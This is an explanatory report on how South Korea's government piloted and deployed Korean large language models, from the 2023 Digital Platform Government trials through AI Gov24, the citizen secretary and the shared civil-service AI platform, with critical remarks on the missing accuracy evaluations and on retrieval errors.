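# Large language models in South Korean government services: the Digital Platform Government pilots and what followed

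## Who organised the pilots and how they were funded

Digital Platform Government (DPG) was a South Korean programme to link government data and services on shared platforms. Yoon Suk Yeol promised it in his 2022 presidential campaign, and his administration, which lasted until 2025, used a presidential committee to steer it. From 2023 the programme also organised and paid for trials of Korean large language models in public administration. These models learn from very large amounts of text and can answer questions, summarise documents and write drafts. Ministries, cities and public institutions tried them on work ranging from patent examination to call centres. The trials led to the shared AI platform that civil servants have been piloting since November 2025.

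The language models were a small part of a larger plan. In slides from June 2023, *Starting the Journey to Digital Platform Government* (2023), the Presidential Committee on the Digital Platform Government (DPG) promised to connect 1,500 types of public service at a single entry point by 2026 and to notify citizens of 1,021 kinds of benefit. It also wanted to "create world's first use case of hyper-scale AI in government settings", with welfare services and civil petitions (the requests and complaints that citizens file with the state) among the first uses. Its milestones up to 2025 included an "AI welfare assistant", a conversational bot for public services and the conversion of official documents into a form that AI systems could read. The committee also aimed for two billion US dollars in DPG exports.

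### The terms and the models

Hyperscale AI (초거대 AI) is the Korean policy term for large models trained on very large amounts of data, in practice large language models. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact, such as an invented law or court ruling. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system first finds relevant documents and then has the model answer from them. Users can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine its output, and run the model on their own machines.

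Three Korean model families come up repeatedly. Naver, the country's leading search company, designed HyperCLOVA X around Korean language and culture, though the model also handles English and code. LG AI Research, the LG group's AI laboratory, makes EXAONE and has released the weights of several versions. The telecommunications company KT makes Mi:dm.

### One committee, two ministries and an agency

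President Yoon launched the Digital Platform Government Committee on 2 September 2022, as Cha reported in *President Yoon's Direct Digital Platform Government Committee Launched*. (The OECD's *Digital Government Review of Korea* gives the year as 2023, which is when the committee's strategy came out.) Its members were 19 outside experts and four government officials: the ministers of finance, science and the interior, and the head of the data protection commission. Koh Jean (also spelled Ko Jin or Go Jin in the press) chaired it when the pilots began. A secretariat of 64 people did the daily work.

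The committee had a coordinating role, while legal responsibility for digital government lay, and still lies, with the Ministry of the Interior and Safety (MOIS). According to the OECD, MOIS approves central government's digital projects, sets common technical standards and can order outside reviews of project performance. Since 2021 it has also been legally responsible for overseeing and supporting the use of AI in public institutions. The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) looks after the digital economy, including the AI industry. Both ministries rely on the National Information Society Agency (NIA), a public body that began in 1984 as a computer training centre and now manages many government digital projects.

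The committee and MSIT announced the language model trials and NIA carried them out, although the description above would lead one to expect MOIS to run them. The ministry for the AI industry was therefore sponsoring experiments in administration. From the start, the trials were meant both to find uses for the models in government and to find customers for the companies that made them. The first year's list of beneficiaries reflects this, since private firms outnumbered public bodies by almost two to one.

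### Access to a model and the building of a service

NIA ran two kinds of support, which press reports often confuse. Under the first, the state paid for an organisation to use an existing model temporarily and get advice on how to use it. Under the second, the state paid a group of companies to build a new service for a named public body. A city listed as a participant in the first programme may have received only training and a trial account.

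The access programme began in the summer of 2023. NIA first chose four suppliers: Naver, KT and two smaller AI companies, Maum AI and VAIV. An NIA official told KED Global, in *KT, Naver chosen as suppliers of S.Korea's hyperscale AI project* (2023), that the four had shown their models to be commercially viable and ready for service. Organisations that wanted support could then compare the models and choose one, with NIA acting as intermediary. The programme covered platform fees, consulting and training.

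Baek, in *Naver, KT, Maum AI to help state-run agencies, SMEs use AI services*, counted 125 users (44 public agencies and 81 small and medium-sized firms), while KED Global counted 124. Public agencies were to explore tasks such as summarising and drafting documents. Suwon was among the cities that joined, and an official there spoke of laying the ground for the city's own hyperscale AI platform in 2024, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Suwon City Accelerates AI Ecosystem Development Project*. The government also planned to encourage agencies to move from the free trial to buying or subscribing to AI services. Neither Baek nor KED Global gives the cost of the programme.

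In 2024, by Naver's count, 36 organisations chose its cloud and AI subsidiary, Naver Cloud, as their supplier, The Asia Business Daily reported in *Naver Cloud Selected Consecutively for 'Super Large AI' Project*. Naver Cloud offered them consulting, a proof of concept (a small test of whether an idea works) and some tuning to their needs. The programme was open to companies as well as public institutions, so 36 is an upper limit on the public bodies among them. The total for the year across all suppliers must be higher, because there were others, including the chatbot company Makebot.

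In the programme's third round, VAIV worked with six organisations, including the city of Busan and the National Pension Service. By then the focus had moved from chat and summaries to AI agents, which carry out a task in several steps. Venture Square's *Vibe Company has been selected as a provider of "super-large AI-based platform"* describes trials of agents tailored to each organisation's work.

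The budget for building language model services rose about nineteenfold, from 400 million won in 2023 to 7.7 billion won (between five and six million US dollars) in 2024. The money went to eight projects in three tracks: general administration, specialised administration and social problems. These figures are from The Asia Business Daily's *AI Supports Returning Farmers and Labor Supervision*. The 2024 amount was about 0.8 percent of that year's final DPG budget, which was 938.6 billion won according to the same newspaper's *Apply for Civil Complaints Without Documents*.

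In September 2023 the committee had proposed spending 11 billion won on services based on private companies' hyperscale AI, and expected the money to produce 100 of them, according to *Yoon Government Shows Commitment to Digital Transformation* in The Asia Business Daily. The eight projects in 2024 fell far short of that target if the committee meant finished services. But it may have been counting every organisation that tried out a model, in which case the access programme would close much of the gap.

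### One project from selection to delivery

The service for young farmers shows how the second programme worked. NIA invited proposals under the three tracks, and one of the three winning entries in the specialised track paired the Rural Development Administration, which needed the service, with a consortium led by Naver Cloud. The Rural Development Administration had the agricultural data, and Naver Cloud was to help connect it to HyperCLOVA X so that newcomers to farming could ask about techniques and rural life. The other two winning entries in the track were for labour inspectors and patent examiners. Koh then held a signing ceremony for all eight projects, where the ministries, agencies and suppliers went through each project's goals and plan.

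The eight projects cost an average of a little over 960 million won each, but The Asia Business Daily gives no price for the farming service or any other single project. Nor does it give the criteria NIA used to score the bids, or the test a finished service had to pass before the state accepted it. A vendor's statement that a project succeeded tells us little if we don't know what the contract asked for.

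In *민간투자(PPP) 기반 공공 SW 사업 혁신*, an article on private investment in public software, the NIA researcher 이 describes how public AI projects usually run. The government fixes detailed requirements before it invites bids, and it often pays from a single year's budget. The contractor therefore concentrates on building the system, and running and improving it depends on a later budget that may never come. 이 writes that quite a few AI trials have lapsed this way even after they had shown a technical effect and user demand, and that the data and experience from them became a sunk cost. The passage is about public AI trials in general and does not name any of the eight projects of 2024, but those projects had the same sponsor and much the same form, so at least one of them probably had this problem.

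이, an NIA researcher, proposes a "bridge programme" to pay for the legal advice, planning and demand analysis that a trial needs before it can become a permanent service. This suggests that the support programmes had until then mostly left this step to the agencies.

### The plan for a single government model

In March 2024 the committee was considering giving the state one language model of its own instead of running many small trials with several suppliers. The Asia Business Daily, in *National LLM to Be Developed by 2025*, reported that the government was in talks with Naver and SK Telecom and wanted the model in place by 2025. The model would be trained on material that ministries produce, including laws and ordinances, press releases, presidential speeches, briefing papers and statistics.

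The committee wanted citizens to be able to put their questions to one chatbot instead of searching each ministry's website. It also wanted officials to have help with records, and especially with handovers. Korean civil servants change posts every two or three years, and companies that had requested regulatory changes complained that they had to explain their case again to each new official. A committee official argued that new officials could get the background from a model trained on the files.

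The official said that the plan needed private investment and that, as a first attempt, it had made everyone cautious. Ordinary bidding seemed unsuitable because the project would tie the government closely to its supplier, and giving a company sensitive documents raised security concerns. The government was therefore considering a model that the city of Daegu had used, a public-private partnership in which companies put up part of the capital.

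Korean law provides for this kind of financing in software. 이 distinguishes two forms. In one, the company recovers its investment from users' fees. In the other, the government pays the company. 이 recommends this second form for internal administration, where there is nobody to charge. A model for civil servants seems to belong to the second form, in which case private capital would have spread the cost over time without removing it from the public budget.

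At the time of the report, the committee was still reviewing whether to adopt the plan as policy. Koh also promoted the idea at the signing ceremony for the 2024 projects, where he called for a model exclusive to the government and for exporting it if it succeeded. In November 2025, the government began piloting the common AI platform, on which ministries and local governments share models, data and computing power. The platform serves some of the same purposes as the single model planned in March 2024, but it is not that model. It is unclear whether officials formally dropped the plan or folded it into the platform.

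### After the committee

The end of the DPG committee is hard to date. Yoon set up a second body, the Presidential Committee on AI, on 26 September 2024. *Declaration of a "National All-Out Effort" by the Public and Private Sectors* (Office of the President of the Republic of Korea, 2024) already refers to Koh as the former chairman of the DPG committee. The committee continued after he left, and sent an official to a meeting on AI security on 28 March, according to a presidential office notice that gives no year but is most likely from 2025.

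Lee Jae Myung became president in June 2025. On 2 September, his cabinet approved a new National AI Strategy Committee, chaired by the president and including 13 ministers and ministerial officials (MLex, *South Korea approves creation of reorganized, strengthened AI committee*, 2025). Yoo (2025), in *South Korea launches reorganized AI committee to speed up sector's development*, wrote that it replaced "a similar body from the previous administration". That description fits Yoon's AI committee better than the DPG committee. None of these official statements and news reports gives a closing date for the DPG committee.

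Its work went to more than one successor. MOIS leads the Lee administration's task of building the world's leading "AI government", while MSIT leads most of the other AI tasks, according to 정's article on the public sector's move from digital technology to AI, *디지털에서 AI로, 다시 살펴볼 보완점*. MOIS therefore now has the political mandate as well as the legal one. The strategy committee coordinates, and its February 2026 action plan, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획*, includes AI in the public sector as one of 12 fields.

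The strategy committee's duties grew after a battery caught fire at the state data centre in Daejeon on 26 September 2025. The fire stopped all 709 government systems there, and full recovery took 95 days. Two days after it broke out, Lee told the committee to redesign the management of national information systems from the ground up, as the committee recounts in *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026). The committee thus took on a problem its predecessor had complained about, that ministries each kept their own closed systems. The government aims to bring On-AI, its AI-supported work management system, to 47 central agencies by the end of 2026, according to 안 (2026), in *이재명 정부 2년차, "손에 잡히는 성과" 속도전*.

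### People from the vendors

Two people from the companies that make these models have held senior posts in this structure. One of them, Ha Jung-woo, headed Naver Cloud's AI Innovation centre while chairing the DPG committee's subcommittee on AI and data and leading its task force on hyperscale public AI. He listed these posts on the first slide of a lecture in April 2024, 하 (2024), *초거대AI가 불러온 대변화와 우리의 대응전략*. In the lecture he argued for "sovereign AI", the view that a country needs its own models to avoid cultural as well as technical dependence, and presented Naver's services based on HyperCLOVA X. In the same year Naver Cloud supplied the access programme and took part in three of the eight service projects. NIA ran both programmes, and neither Ha's slides nor The Asia Business Daily's report on Naver's selection links him to the choice of suppliers.

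Bae Kyung-hoon headed LG AI Research in June 2023, when he joined the science minister, the chief executive of Naver Cloud and Koh at the founding of an AI industry council. LG was not among the four suppliers that NIA chose that year. By August 2026 Bae was deputy prime minister and minister of science, and Ha was vice-chair of the National AI Strategy Committee, as 장 (2026) reported in *"李 정부 AI 라인 공백 끝났다"*. Ha chaired the committee's third plenary meeting on 6 November 2026, according to 박 (2026) in *기본법 우선 등 'AI 입법 프레임워크' 나왔다*.

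None of these accounts mentions a conflict-of-interest complaint against either man or an official response to one. Most are short reports on contracts and appointments, so this is only weak evidence that nobody complained.

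## What the ministry projects and citizen services did

The eight services that NIA paid for in 2024 ranged from help for labour inspectors to a screening tool for children who learn slowly. The Asia Business Daily listed them after the signing ceremony in July 2024. The table's information on models comes from Naver Cloud's announcement a day later, in the same newspaper.

| Service | Public body | Lead company | Model |
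|---|---|---|---|
| Research support | National Research Council for Economics, Humanities and Social Sciences | AhnLab Cloudmate | HyperCLOVA X |
| Fire safety | Seoul Fire and Disaster Headquarters | Iris Frontier | Probably HyperCLOVA X |
| Military construction paperwork | Ministry of National Defense | SQI Soft | Unknown |
| Labour inspection | Ministry of Employment and Labor | Maum AI | Unknown |
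| Advice for young farmers | Rural Development Administration | Naver Cloud | HyperCLOVA X |
| Patent examination | Korean Intellectual Property Office | Saltlux | Unknown |
| Communication support for people with disabilities | Special schools | AirPass | Unknown |
| Early detection of slow learners | Chonnam National University Children's Hospital | Jaranda | Unknown |

Naver Cloud led only one of its three projects. It named HyperCLOVA X as the model for research and farming. For fire safety it mentioned only "AI", though it had little reason to use another company's model. Maum AI was one of the four model suppliers that NIA chose in 2023, so it may well have used its own model for the labour inspectors. LG and KT led none of the eight projects. A consortium could have used LG's EXAONE or KT's Mi:dm without saying so, but there is no sign that one did.

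### Labour inspectors, patent examiners and military construction

*Leveraging AI for government transformation*, a chapter of the OECD's review of Korean digital government, seems to describe three of these systems. It does not link them to NIA's programme or name the vendors, so they can be matched only by the tasks they perform. The match is close for labour inspection and patents.

The system summarises and analyses the employee's and employer's statements in a complaint so that the labour inspector can find the important issues sooner. It also uses predictive analytics, but the OECD does not explain what the system predicts. Presumably the inspector still decides the case. It is less clear whether anyone has to compare the summary with the original statements. If the summary leaves out a verbal promise by the employer, an inspector who reads only the summary will miss it.

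The OECD concludes that the system makes inspectors more productive and protects vulnerable workers better, but gives no numbers for either. To assess these claims, readers would need to know at least how long a case took before and after the system was introduced, and how often inspectors had to correct a summary.

The patent office's system includes a chatbot that examiners can ask about law and procedure. It helps them identify grounds for rejecting an application, search for earlier or similar patents, and follow an examination from start to finish. Examiners can easily spot an irrelevant patent in the results by reading it. An earlier patent that the search misses is a bigger problem, because the office may then grant a patent it should have refused. To measure how often the search misses patents, the office would have to run the system on old applications for which examiners had already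 found the relevant patents. The OECD does not report any test of this kind.

The defence ministry's project is probably the one the OECD calls a "co-pilot" for building law. It has separate parts that help officials with permits and approvals, give designers the regulations that apply to a building, and give people with complaints legal interpretations and earlier cases.

The OECD describes all three systems in the present tense, which suggests that they continued after the 2024 contracts ended, but it does not say how many people use them. The same chapter gives results for a fourth system, a tool for drafting public tender documents that was not one of the eight projects. It reportedly cut preparation time by 70 percent while keeping 99.9 percent accuracy in regulatory compliance. The OECD does not say how long the documents took before, how many were in the sample, or who counted the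 errors. Without such details, a similar figure for the labour or patent system would be weak evidence of how well it works.

### The patent office and EXAONE

A year before the Saltlux project, the patent office agreed to build a patent AI with LG. LG (2023) announced on 14 July 2023 that its AI laboratory would train a model called EXAONE Universe on the office's patent information. The office wanted to use the model to search, classify and summarise patent documents. Bae Kyung-hoon, who later became science minister, attended the signing of the agreement.

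Kim (2023), in *LG AI Research launches patent screening AI*, reported the same agreement. Despite the word "launches" in the headline, the two sides had only signed a deal to develop the system. The patent office was to supply both the patent information and the training data.

Nothing in these accounts connects the EXAONE system that LG and the patent office planned to the chatbot the OECD says examiners later had. The OECD calls the chatbot a patent examination support service, which is almost exactly NIA's name for the project that went to the Saltlux consortium. The office may have used both companies' models for different tasks, or the EXAONE project may have ended early.

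### Fire safety, farming and the children's projects

Naver Cloud said firefighters would use the fire safety service to analyse a building's architectural drawings, and citizens would use it to check which fire safety equipment an inspected building needs. Analysing drawings is harder than answering questions from documents, because the system has to read the drawing correctly before it can apply any rules. An error could leave a building without legally required equipment. Naver Cloud did not say whether a fire officer would confirm the result before a citizen saw it.

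The research service, like the farming one, was to connect HyperCLOVA X to the public body's own data. The vendor gave both descriptions at the start of the work.

There is one indirect clue about what became of the farming service. *복지·세금도 AI가 24시간 상담…2027년 ‘AI국민비서’ 도입* (박, 2026) reports that in August 2026 MOIS presented a plan for round-the-clock AI advice in five fields, including agriculture. Farmers are to get advice on pests, growing techniques and farm policy. The 2024 project covered many of the same topics, but the new service is for all farmers, not just young ones. It may build on the old service, or the old one may have lapsed and the government may be starting again.

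Even less is public about the two projects for children and people with disabilities. The communication service is "multimodal", meaning it handles images or sound as well as text. The tool for slow learners has the most demanding task of the eight in one respect, because it singles out individual children. A hospital would need to compare the tool's results with independent diagnoses to find out how many slow learners it misses and how many other children it flags by mistake. No evaluation of this kind seems to be public for any of the eight projects.

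### AI Gov24 and its three-month trial

MOIS has published much more about AI Gov24, the generative AI search and guidance service on Gov24, the state's portal for certificates and applications. People who used the older search had trouble if they did not know the official name of what they needed. With AI Gov24, they can type something like "I've moved house", and the service recommends procedures and benefits and links to the application. According to the technology news site DigitalToday, the ministry is connecting AI Gov24 to the services of 325 organisations, including central ministries, local governments and public institutions.

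The trial began on 9 March 2026 and ran for about three months. MOIS collected the figures itself and presented them on 30 June. *말로 민원 신청하고 서류 발급까지…행안부, 'AI정부24' 연말 고도화* (한, 2026) gives the fullest account of the briefing but does not identify the service's language model.

The ministry counted 28.48 million cumulative users and 30.46 million queries within three months, or about 1.07 queries per user. It seems more likely to have counted visits than different people. Otherwise, more than half of South Korea's roughly 52 million inhabitants used the service in that time, and nearly all of them asked only one question.

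Long conversations were rare. If every counted user asked at least one question, at most 7 percent asked a second. The service can apparently take earlier questions into account. In one of the ministry's examples of good service, it did so when a user asked about support during pregnancy and then about the cost of fertility treatment.

Most users typed keywords. 한 reports that 93 percent of queries were keyword searches, mostly names of procedures, while 최 (2026), in *“등본 줘” 말 한마디면 끝*, says 93 percent of users searched by keyword. The difference is small because users averaged only 1.07 queries each. 한's version fits better with the briefing's other figure, that 7 percent of queries were in natural sentences. That makes about 2.1 million queries in natural sentences and 28.3 million keyword searches, many of which an ordinary search engine could have handled.

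Queries written as sentences were somewhat more common among users under 20 (10.8 percent) and those aged 60 and over (8.7 percent). The ministry thinks these groups know fewer administrative terms or prefer to explain their situation. One user wrote, with a spelling mistake, that they were 70, lived alone and wanted to know what benefits the government offered. The service suggested care for older people and a jobs programme. The service is meant for people like this user, but more than nine in ten queries from those aged 60 and over were still keywords.

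MOIS also reported that 54.9 percent of the services the AI recommended led to the application stage. It took this as evidence that the AI goes beyond giving information and connects people to real administrative work. That reading is generous, because people who reach an application form may not submit it or may not qualify. There is also no baseline. People who typed a certificate's exact name into the old search could presumably find the form too, but the ministry did not say how many did.

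Among users, 18.7 percent left while waiting for an answer. Those who wanted something specific, such as a seal certificate or a land document, often gave up once the delay reached six seconds, while people looking for benefits were more patient. For users who already know which certificate they need, a language model that takes six seconds may be worse than the search box it was meant to improve on. The ministry plans to speed up answers to these specific requests.

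None of these numbers measures how often the answers were right. The ministry could test this at fairly low cost by drawing a random sample from the 30 million queries, having the officials responsible for each procedure mark the answers, and running the same queries through the old search for comparison. The June figures include no such test, and no count of the cases in which the service declined to answer because it found no close match in the official data.

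The next step is to let users get certificates by asking for them in conversation and confirming their identity, without filling in an online form. Resident registration certificates and land registers are to come first. 한 says the gradual introduction will start at the end of 2026, and DigitalToday expected AI Gov24 itself to launch officially in the fourth quarter. It is unclear whether either had happened by early December 2026.

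### Certificates through Naver and KakaoTalk

Citizens could already get certificates by conversation in two private apps through the AI citizen secretary (AI 국민비서). This service is separate from AI Gov24, although MOIS opened both trials on the same day. When the ministry signed an agreement with Naver and Kakao on 27 October 2025, it expected a pilot before the end of the year, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver and Kakao Join Hands with Ministry of the Interior and Safety*. The service launched more than two months late.

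Naver's version runs on HyperCLOVA X. Lee, a reporter at DigitalToday, wrote that the user opens the service in the Naver app and asks for a copy of their resident registration. The AI then finds the right certificate and checks what information it needs. The ministry's electronic certificate system issues the certificate, and the user can send it straight to a bank or another registered recipient. The AI also answers questions about fees or the difference between two certificates, and shows its sources.

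Kakao's version runs on Kanana, the company's own model, inside the messaging app KakaoTalk. Kakao (2026) said it had added a second model, Kanana Safeguard, to filter harmful content. Through both versions, users could get about 100 types of certificate and book more than 1,200 public sports facilities, meeting rooms and similar places.

In this design, the language model interprets the user's request and a government system produces the document, so the model has little opportunity to put false information in the certificate. It can still choose the wrong certificate, such as one for the whole household when the bank wants one person's record. If the user does not notice the mistake, the bank will have to.

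The companies also benefit from the arrangement. After a booking, Naver recommends nearby restaurants, using the reviews and location data from its business listings. It also planned to connect the service to its general AI agent. MOIS wants more private AI companies to join and plans a platform to link them to public services, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of the Interior and Safety Launches Pilot Service* (2026). The ministry consulted the National Intelligence Service about security.

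In May 2026 Kakao added voice commands and announced that users could now complete a facility booking without leaving KakaoTalk, as reported in The Asia Business Daily's *Just Say 'Issue My Certificate'... Kakao Adds Voice Feature*. Kakao had already promised in March to handle everything from search to reservation in one step, so perhaps the first version sent users to the ministry's booking site to finish.

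The service was still running in August 2026, when the newspaper Seoul Shinmun (2026), in *“대출 서류 떼줘” 한마디면 AI국민비서가 알아서 척척*, reported praise from users who had needed documents for a housing loan. The numbers of certificates and facilities offered were the same as at the launch, and they do not measure how many people have used the service. For AI Gov24, the ministry published the number of queries and the share of people who gave up, but MOIS, Naver and Kakao seem to have published no such figures for the citizen secretary.

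### CareCall

Naver's CareCall, which was not one of NIA's eight projects, makes automated telephone calls to check on people's welfare. Naver Cloud said in December 2025 that more than 150 local governments had adopted it, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Cloud Introduces Innovative AI Services for Public Administration, Including Naver Works* (2025). That is well over half of the 243 local governments South Korea had at the time, counting provinces and large cities as well as smaller municipalities.

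The count shows that the product sells, but not how many people receive the calls, how many answer them, or how often a call leads a welfare worker to someone in trouble. The report credits CareCall with raising productivity by taking over simple, repetitive tasks, but it gives no measurement. Productivity is also an odd way to judge a welfare check, because a call that takes no staff time but misses an ill person has failed. A local government could check how often the calls miss people in trouble by having welfare workers phone a random sample of recipients shortly after the automated call and comparing the results of the two calls.

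### The services planned for 2026 and 2027

MSIT has meanwhile started a new round of projects that resembles the one from 2024. It chose ten tasks in November 2025 and then selected Korean AI companies through an open call, as 김 (2026), in *정부, 'AI 민생 10대 프로젝트' 착수..."연내 국민 체감형 서비스 공개*, reported. Four services are due by the end of 2026:

- a guide to food prices that suggests where to buy and what to substitute
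- tax advice by telephone and chatbot
- tools that look for signs of crisis among children online and for material that sexually exploits them
- a guide to national heritage sites

The other six, including a police enquiry service and business advice for shopkeepers, are due by the middle of 2027. Iris Frontier, which led the fire safety consortium in 2024, seems to be one of the companies involved. Naver, Kakao, LG and KT are not among them.

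KT does take part in another MSIT project, "AI for All", with SK and Kakao. The planned service would be free for all citizens and would make reservations, submit applications and take payments through messaging apps and by telephone. Han (2026), in *'AI for Everyone' to Launch This Year*, reported in September that the partners had held their first meeting and wanted to launch before the end of the year. Much of this sounds like the citizen secretary, which a different ministry runs and which also involves Kakao.

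MOIS plans to bring Gov24, the existing citizen secretary and its benefit notification service together through a single entry point from 2027, according to 박. The DPG committee had promised this for 2026. The combined service will share the name "AI citizen secretary" with the Naver and Kakao pilot, so later figures under that name may not be comparable with the pilot's.

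## How the shared platform for civil servants works and how much it is used

A different company led each of the eight services that NIA paid for in 2024, and each project needed its own model, documents and computing power. If every ministry and city had continued this way, the state would have paid for the same things many times over. MOIS and NIA therefore built the common AI platform (범정부 AI 공통기반) for all of them to share.

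The shared platform's two main aims were to save money and to bring private companies' latest AI safely into internal government work, according to ZDNet Korea's *범정부 AI 공통기반, 챗봇 넘어 에이전트로* (2026). Officials work on a network that the government keeps separate from the public internet, so they can't just open a chatbot in a browser. Without a shared platform, each agency would have to install and secure a model inside that network. Each would also need graphics processors (GPUs), which are scarce and expensive, and a small city would struggle to use them fully.

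In *GovMesh Digest*, Thian summarises an early account of the plan that NIA's Yoo Jae-sin gave at a meeting of governments in Singapore. Yoo's examples of AI already in government included the tools for patent examiners, labour inspectors and young farmers. But Yoo conceded that many uses were still proofs of concept, because agencies had yet to solve problems of data security and full implementation. A small project has trouble solving these problems alone.

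Construction of the platform began in May 2025. In November MOIS and NIA started piloting a chat service on the internal network, and in August 2026 NIA invited bids for a second phase. Since 28 August 2026, an amended law on AI and data in administration has given public bodies a firmer legal basis for using the platform.

### What the platform consists of

In Yoo's description of the platform's bottom layer, the government provides the physical site and private cloud companies run their services inside it. Agencies pay for GPUs, models and the software around them according to use. This makes it cheap to start, but an agency whose staff like the tool will get a bigger bill every year. Many earlier AI trials lacked the recurring operating budget that such bills require.

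Two commercial products run on the machines, Samsung SDS's FabriX and Naver Cloud's Clova Studio for Gov. Products of this kind let an agency choose a model, connect its documents and build a service without writing all the software itself. ZDNet Korea reports that about 30 models are available, some of which handle images as well as text. DigitalToday reported that Naver Cloud had added both Korean and foreign models by the time of a seminar in April.

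Having two suppliers eases the DPG committee's old worry about depending on one company, but an agency's choice of models still depends on what those two companies offer.

The government has added three kinds of data:

- 13 shared document collections for RAG, which draw on laws, administrative rules, press releases and research, among other material
- 126,000 instruction examples, which pair a task with a good answer so that developers can train a model to do official work in the expected form
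- 30,000 evaluation items, which developers use to test a model

NIA could run the evaluation items on all 30 or so models and publish the scores, so that agencies could choose a model by how well it handles Korean administrative questions. No such scores seem to be public.

In the first phase, MOIS and NIA also built two services that any agency can use, one that searches for related information and one that drafts documents. At the April seminar, Naver Cloud demonstrated its own agent, which did both. Given a one-sentence instruction, the agent analysed trends in AI research and produced a file for Hangul, the standard Korean word processor. The demonstration is weak evidence of how well the drafting service performs in everyday work, since the company chose the task.

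### One request, step by step

In this invented example, a mother of two asks her district office whether she can get half off the fee at a public car park. The district used to give the discount to families with three children, but its council lowered the requirement to two in July. The example follows the steps of a typical RAG system, so the platform may differ in detail.

The official pastes the letter into the system and asks for a draft reply. If the mother mentioned in an earlier phone call that the car is registered to her brother, and the official leaves that out of the request, the draft will answer the wrong question.

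The software then searches the documents, which it has already cut into passages. It has converted each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the question in the same way and picks the passages with the closest numbers. The search can easily pick the wrong ordinance, because the old one is almost word for word the same as the new one, and the neighbouring district's may be too. The right ordinance may also be missing, as it is unclear whether the 13 shared collections cover the ordinances of every local government.

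MOIS wants the AI assistant for officials to find the right supporting material 80 percent of the time in 2027, according to *공무원 3만3천명이 쓰는 '온AI'… 성과측정 없이 양에만 집중* (최, 2026). The ministry presents this target as an improvement, so the current rate is presumably lower. At 80 percent, one search in five would fail. If a reply depended on two documents, such as an ordinance and a national law, and the two searches failed independently, the assistant would find both only 64 percent of the time.

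The file format may make the search worse. Much of the government's writing is in HWP, the format of the Hangul word processor, and officials have blamed it for the slow progress of AI in the public sector. 남 (2026), in *HWP 탓하는 정부, 이미 다 읽는 AI… 번지수 틀린 공공 AX*, argues that they are blaming the wrong thing, because ChatGPT and other leading systems already read HWP files and a civil servant has written an open-source converter. They may both be partly right, since a program can extract every word from a file and still lose track of which fee belongs to which row of a table. MOIS introduced "AI-friendly" documents in March 2026, but older files don't benefit until someone converts them.

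The system then passes a few passages to the model together with the question. If these include the article that grants the discount but not the supplementary provision at the end, under which the change takes effect only in January, the model lacks the information to answer that the mother must wait.

Even with the right passages, the model may overlook a condition when it writes the draft, or add a plausible detail that is in none of them. For example, it may add a requirement to bring a family certificate because many other districts ask for one.

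Finally, the official checks the draft. A link to the source helps with some errors, since the official can compare the draft with the text, but it does not help much if the search found the old ordinance. The official opens the link, sees that it requires three children, and sends the mother a refusal. To catch the mistake, the official would have to look up the current ordinance independently, which takes some of the time the system was meant to save.

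### The second phase

NIA's August 2026 tender was worth 6.6 billion won, somewhat less than the combined cost of the eight 2024 projects. Bidding closed on 25 August, and the work is due 180 days after the contract is signed, so the deadline cannot fall before late February 2027. It is unclear who won. According to ZDNet Korea, the terms require the winner to work with Samsung SDS and Naver Cloud, so both companies will stay on the platform whoever won.

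The most interesting addition is an agent that checks what an official has written against laws, administrative rules and ordinances. It is meant to support the human check, the last step of the example. Whether it would have helped the mother of two depends on how it finds the rules. If it used the same search as the drafting service, it would probably find the same outdated ordinance and approve the refusal. NIA plans 20,000 evaluation items for the new agents. Some should test recent changes in the law, because an agent that works only on stable law will give officials false confidence.

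NIA also wants to merge the agencies' separate document collections into one standard collection and let agencies draw on each other's documents. Where merging is impractical, agencies may connect their collections through the Model Context Protocol, a common way of linking models to outside data and tools. A bigger collection is more likely to contain the right ordinance, but it will also contain more ordinances that resemble it, so the search will need reliable information on where and when each one applies.

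A further 84,000 instruction examples will bring the total to 210,000. The second phase is also meant to deliver an "AI gateway" through which agencies can select and manage private companies' models that the two existing platforms don't offer. The contractor is also to connect the administrative network to the internet so that AI services can search current outside material, and to prove that the connection works in at least one use.

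Government bodies are still developing separate AI projects alongside the shared platform. 최 reports that in 2026 the government is spending about 19.6 billion won to help 12 central and local bodies build their own AI services, roughly three times the budget of the platform's second phase. These projects need not duplicate the platform, because services can run on it, and the government has issued a guide to planning, budgeting, contracting, building and operating them there. How much money this saves depends on how many of the 12 use the shared models and processors, and that number does not seem to be public.

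### On-AI and Naver Works

The common AI platform is mainly for agencies to build on, and officials may not notice it. At their desks they see On-AI (온AI), which brings conversational AI and private companies' collaboration software into the internal network. According to Seoul Shinmun's *“보고서에 회의록 정리까지”* (2026), officials use it to write up minutes, draft reports, search and summarise material, and report to superiors by phone.

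MOIS launched the mobile version on 30 April 2026. Until then, reports and approvals were often delayed because officials at central ministries had little access to internal documents outside the office, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Even Document Transfers Were Difficult... Rigid Government Administration Transformed by AI*. Now they can open documents, join meetings and share files through a messenger. Mobile access could well be the most useful part of On-AI, and it doesn't need a language model. If On-AI saves time, evaluators will have to separate the time saved by the AI from the time saved by letting officials work outside the office.

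Samsung SDS and Naver Cloud both supply the common platform and compete to provide On-AI to the ministries (강, 2026, *공공 업무플랫폼 '온AI' 확산 속도…삼성SDS·네이버, 47개 기관 놓고 경쟁*). In March 2026, after a pilot, MOIS, MSIT and the Ministry of Food and Drug Safety chose Naver Cloud's product, Naver Works, as their official collaboration tool. Naver Cloud hopes to extend it to more than 700,000 civil servants.

Naver Cloud announced three new functions in August. The first lets officials search the web with Naver's AI search from inside the administrative network and see the results alongside their ministry's documents. The second, Page, lets several people write a document together, starting from Hangul, Excel, Word or PDF files. The third, EASY, is due for full release in the first half of 2027 and builds an agent from a plain-language description of a task. Officials can follow what the agent does, approve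 each stage and go back to an earlier version if something goes wrong, according to iNews24's *네이버클라우드, 공공업무 AI '검색-문서-에이전트' 3박자 혁신 구축* (2026).

Page deserves some caution because finished pages go into the ministry's knowledge base, where the AI uses them to answer later questions. Naver Cloud's head of product strategy told the audience that the answers would get much better as pages accumulate, but that depends on the pages being correct. If an official saves a page with the old car park rule, the next official's search may find it, and a mistake from one AI draft will look like the ministry's established view. A ministry could limit the damage by keeping AI-written pages apart from laws and official guidance, or having someone approve each page before the system can use it. ZDNet Korea's *네이버웍스, 공무원 업무에 AI 검색·에이전트 잇는다* (2026) describes the cycle of writing, storing and reusing pages but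 mentions no such approval step.

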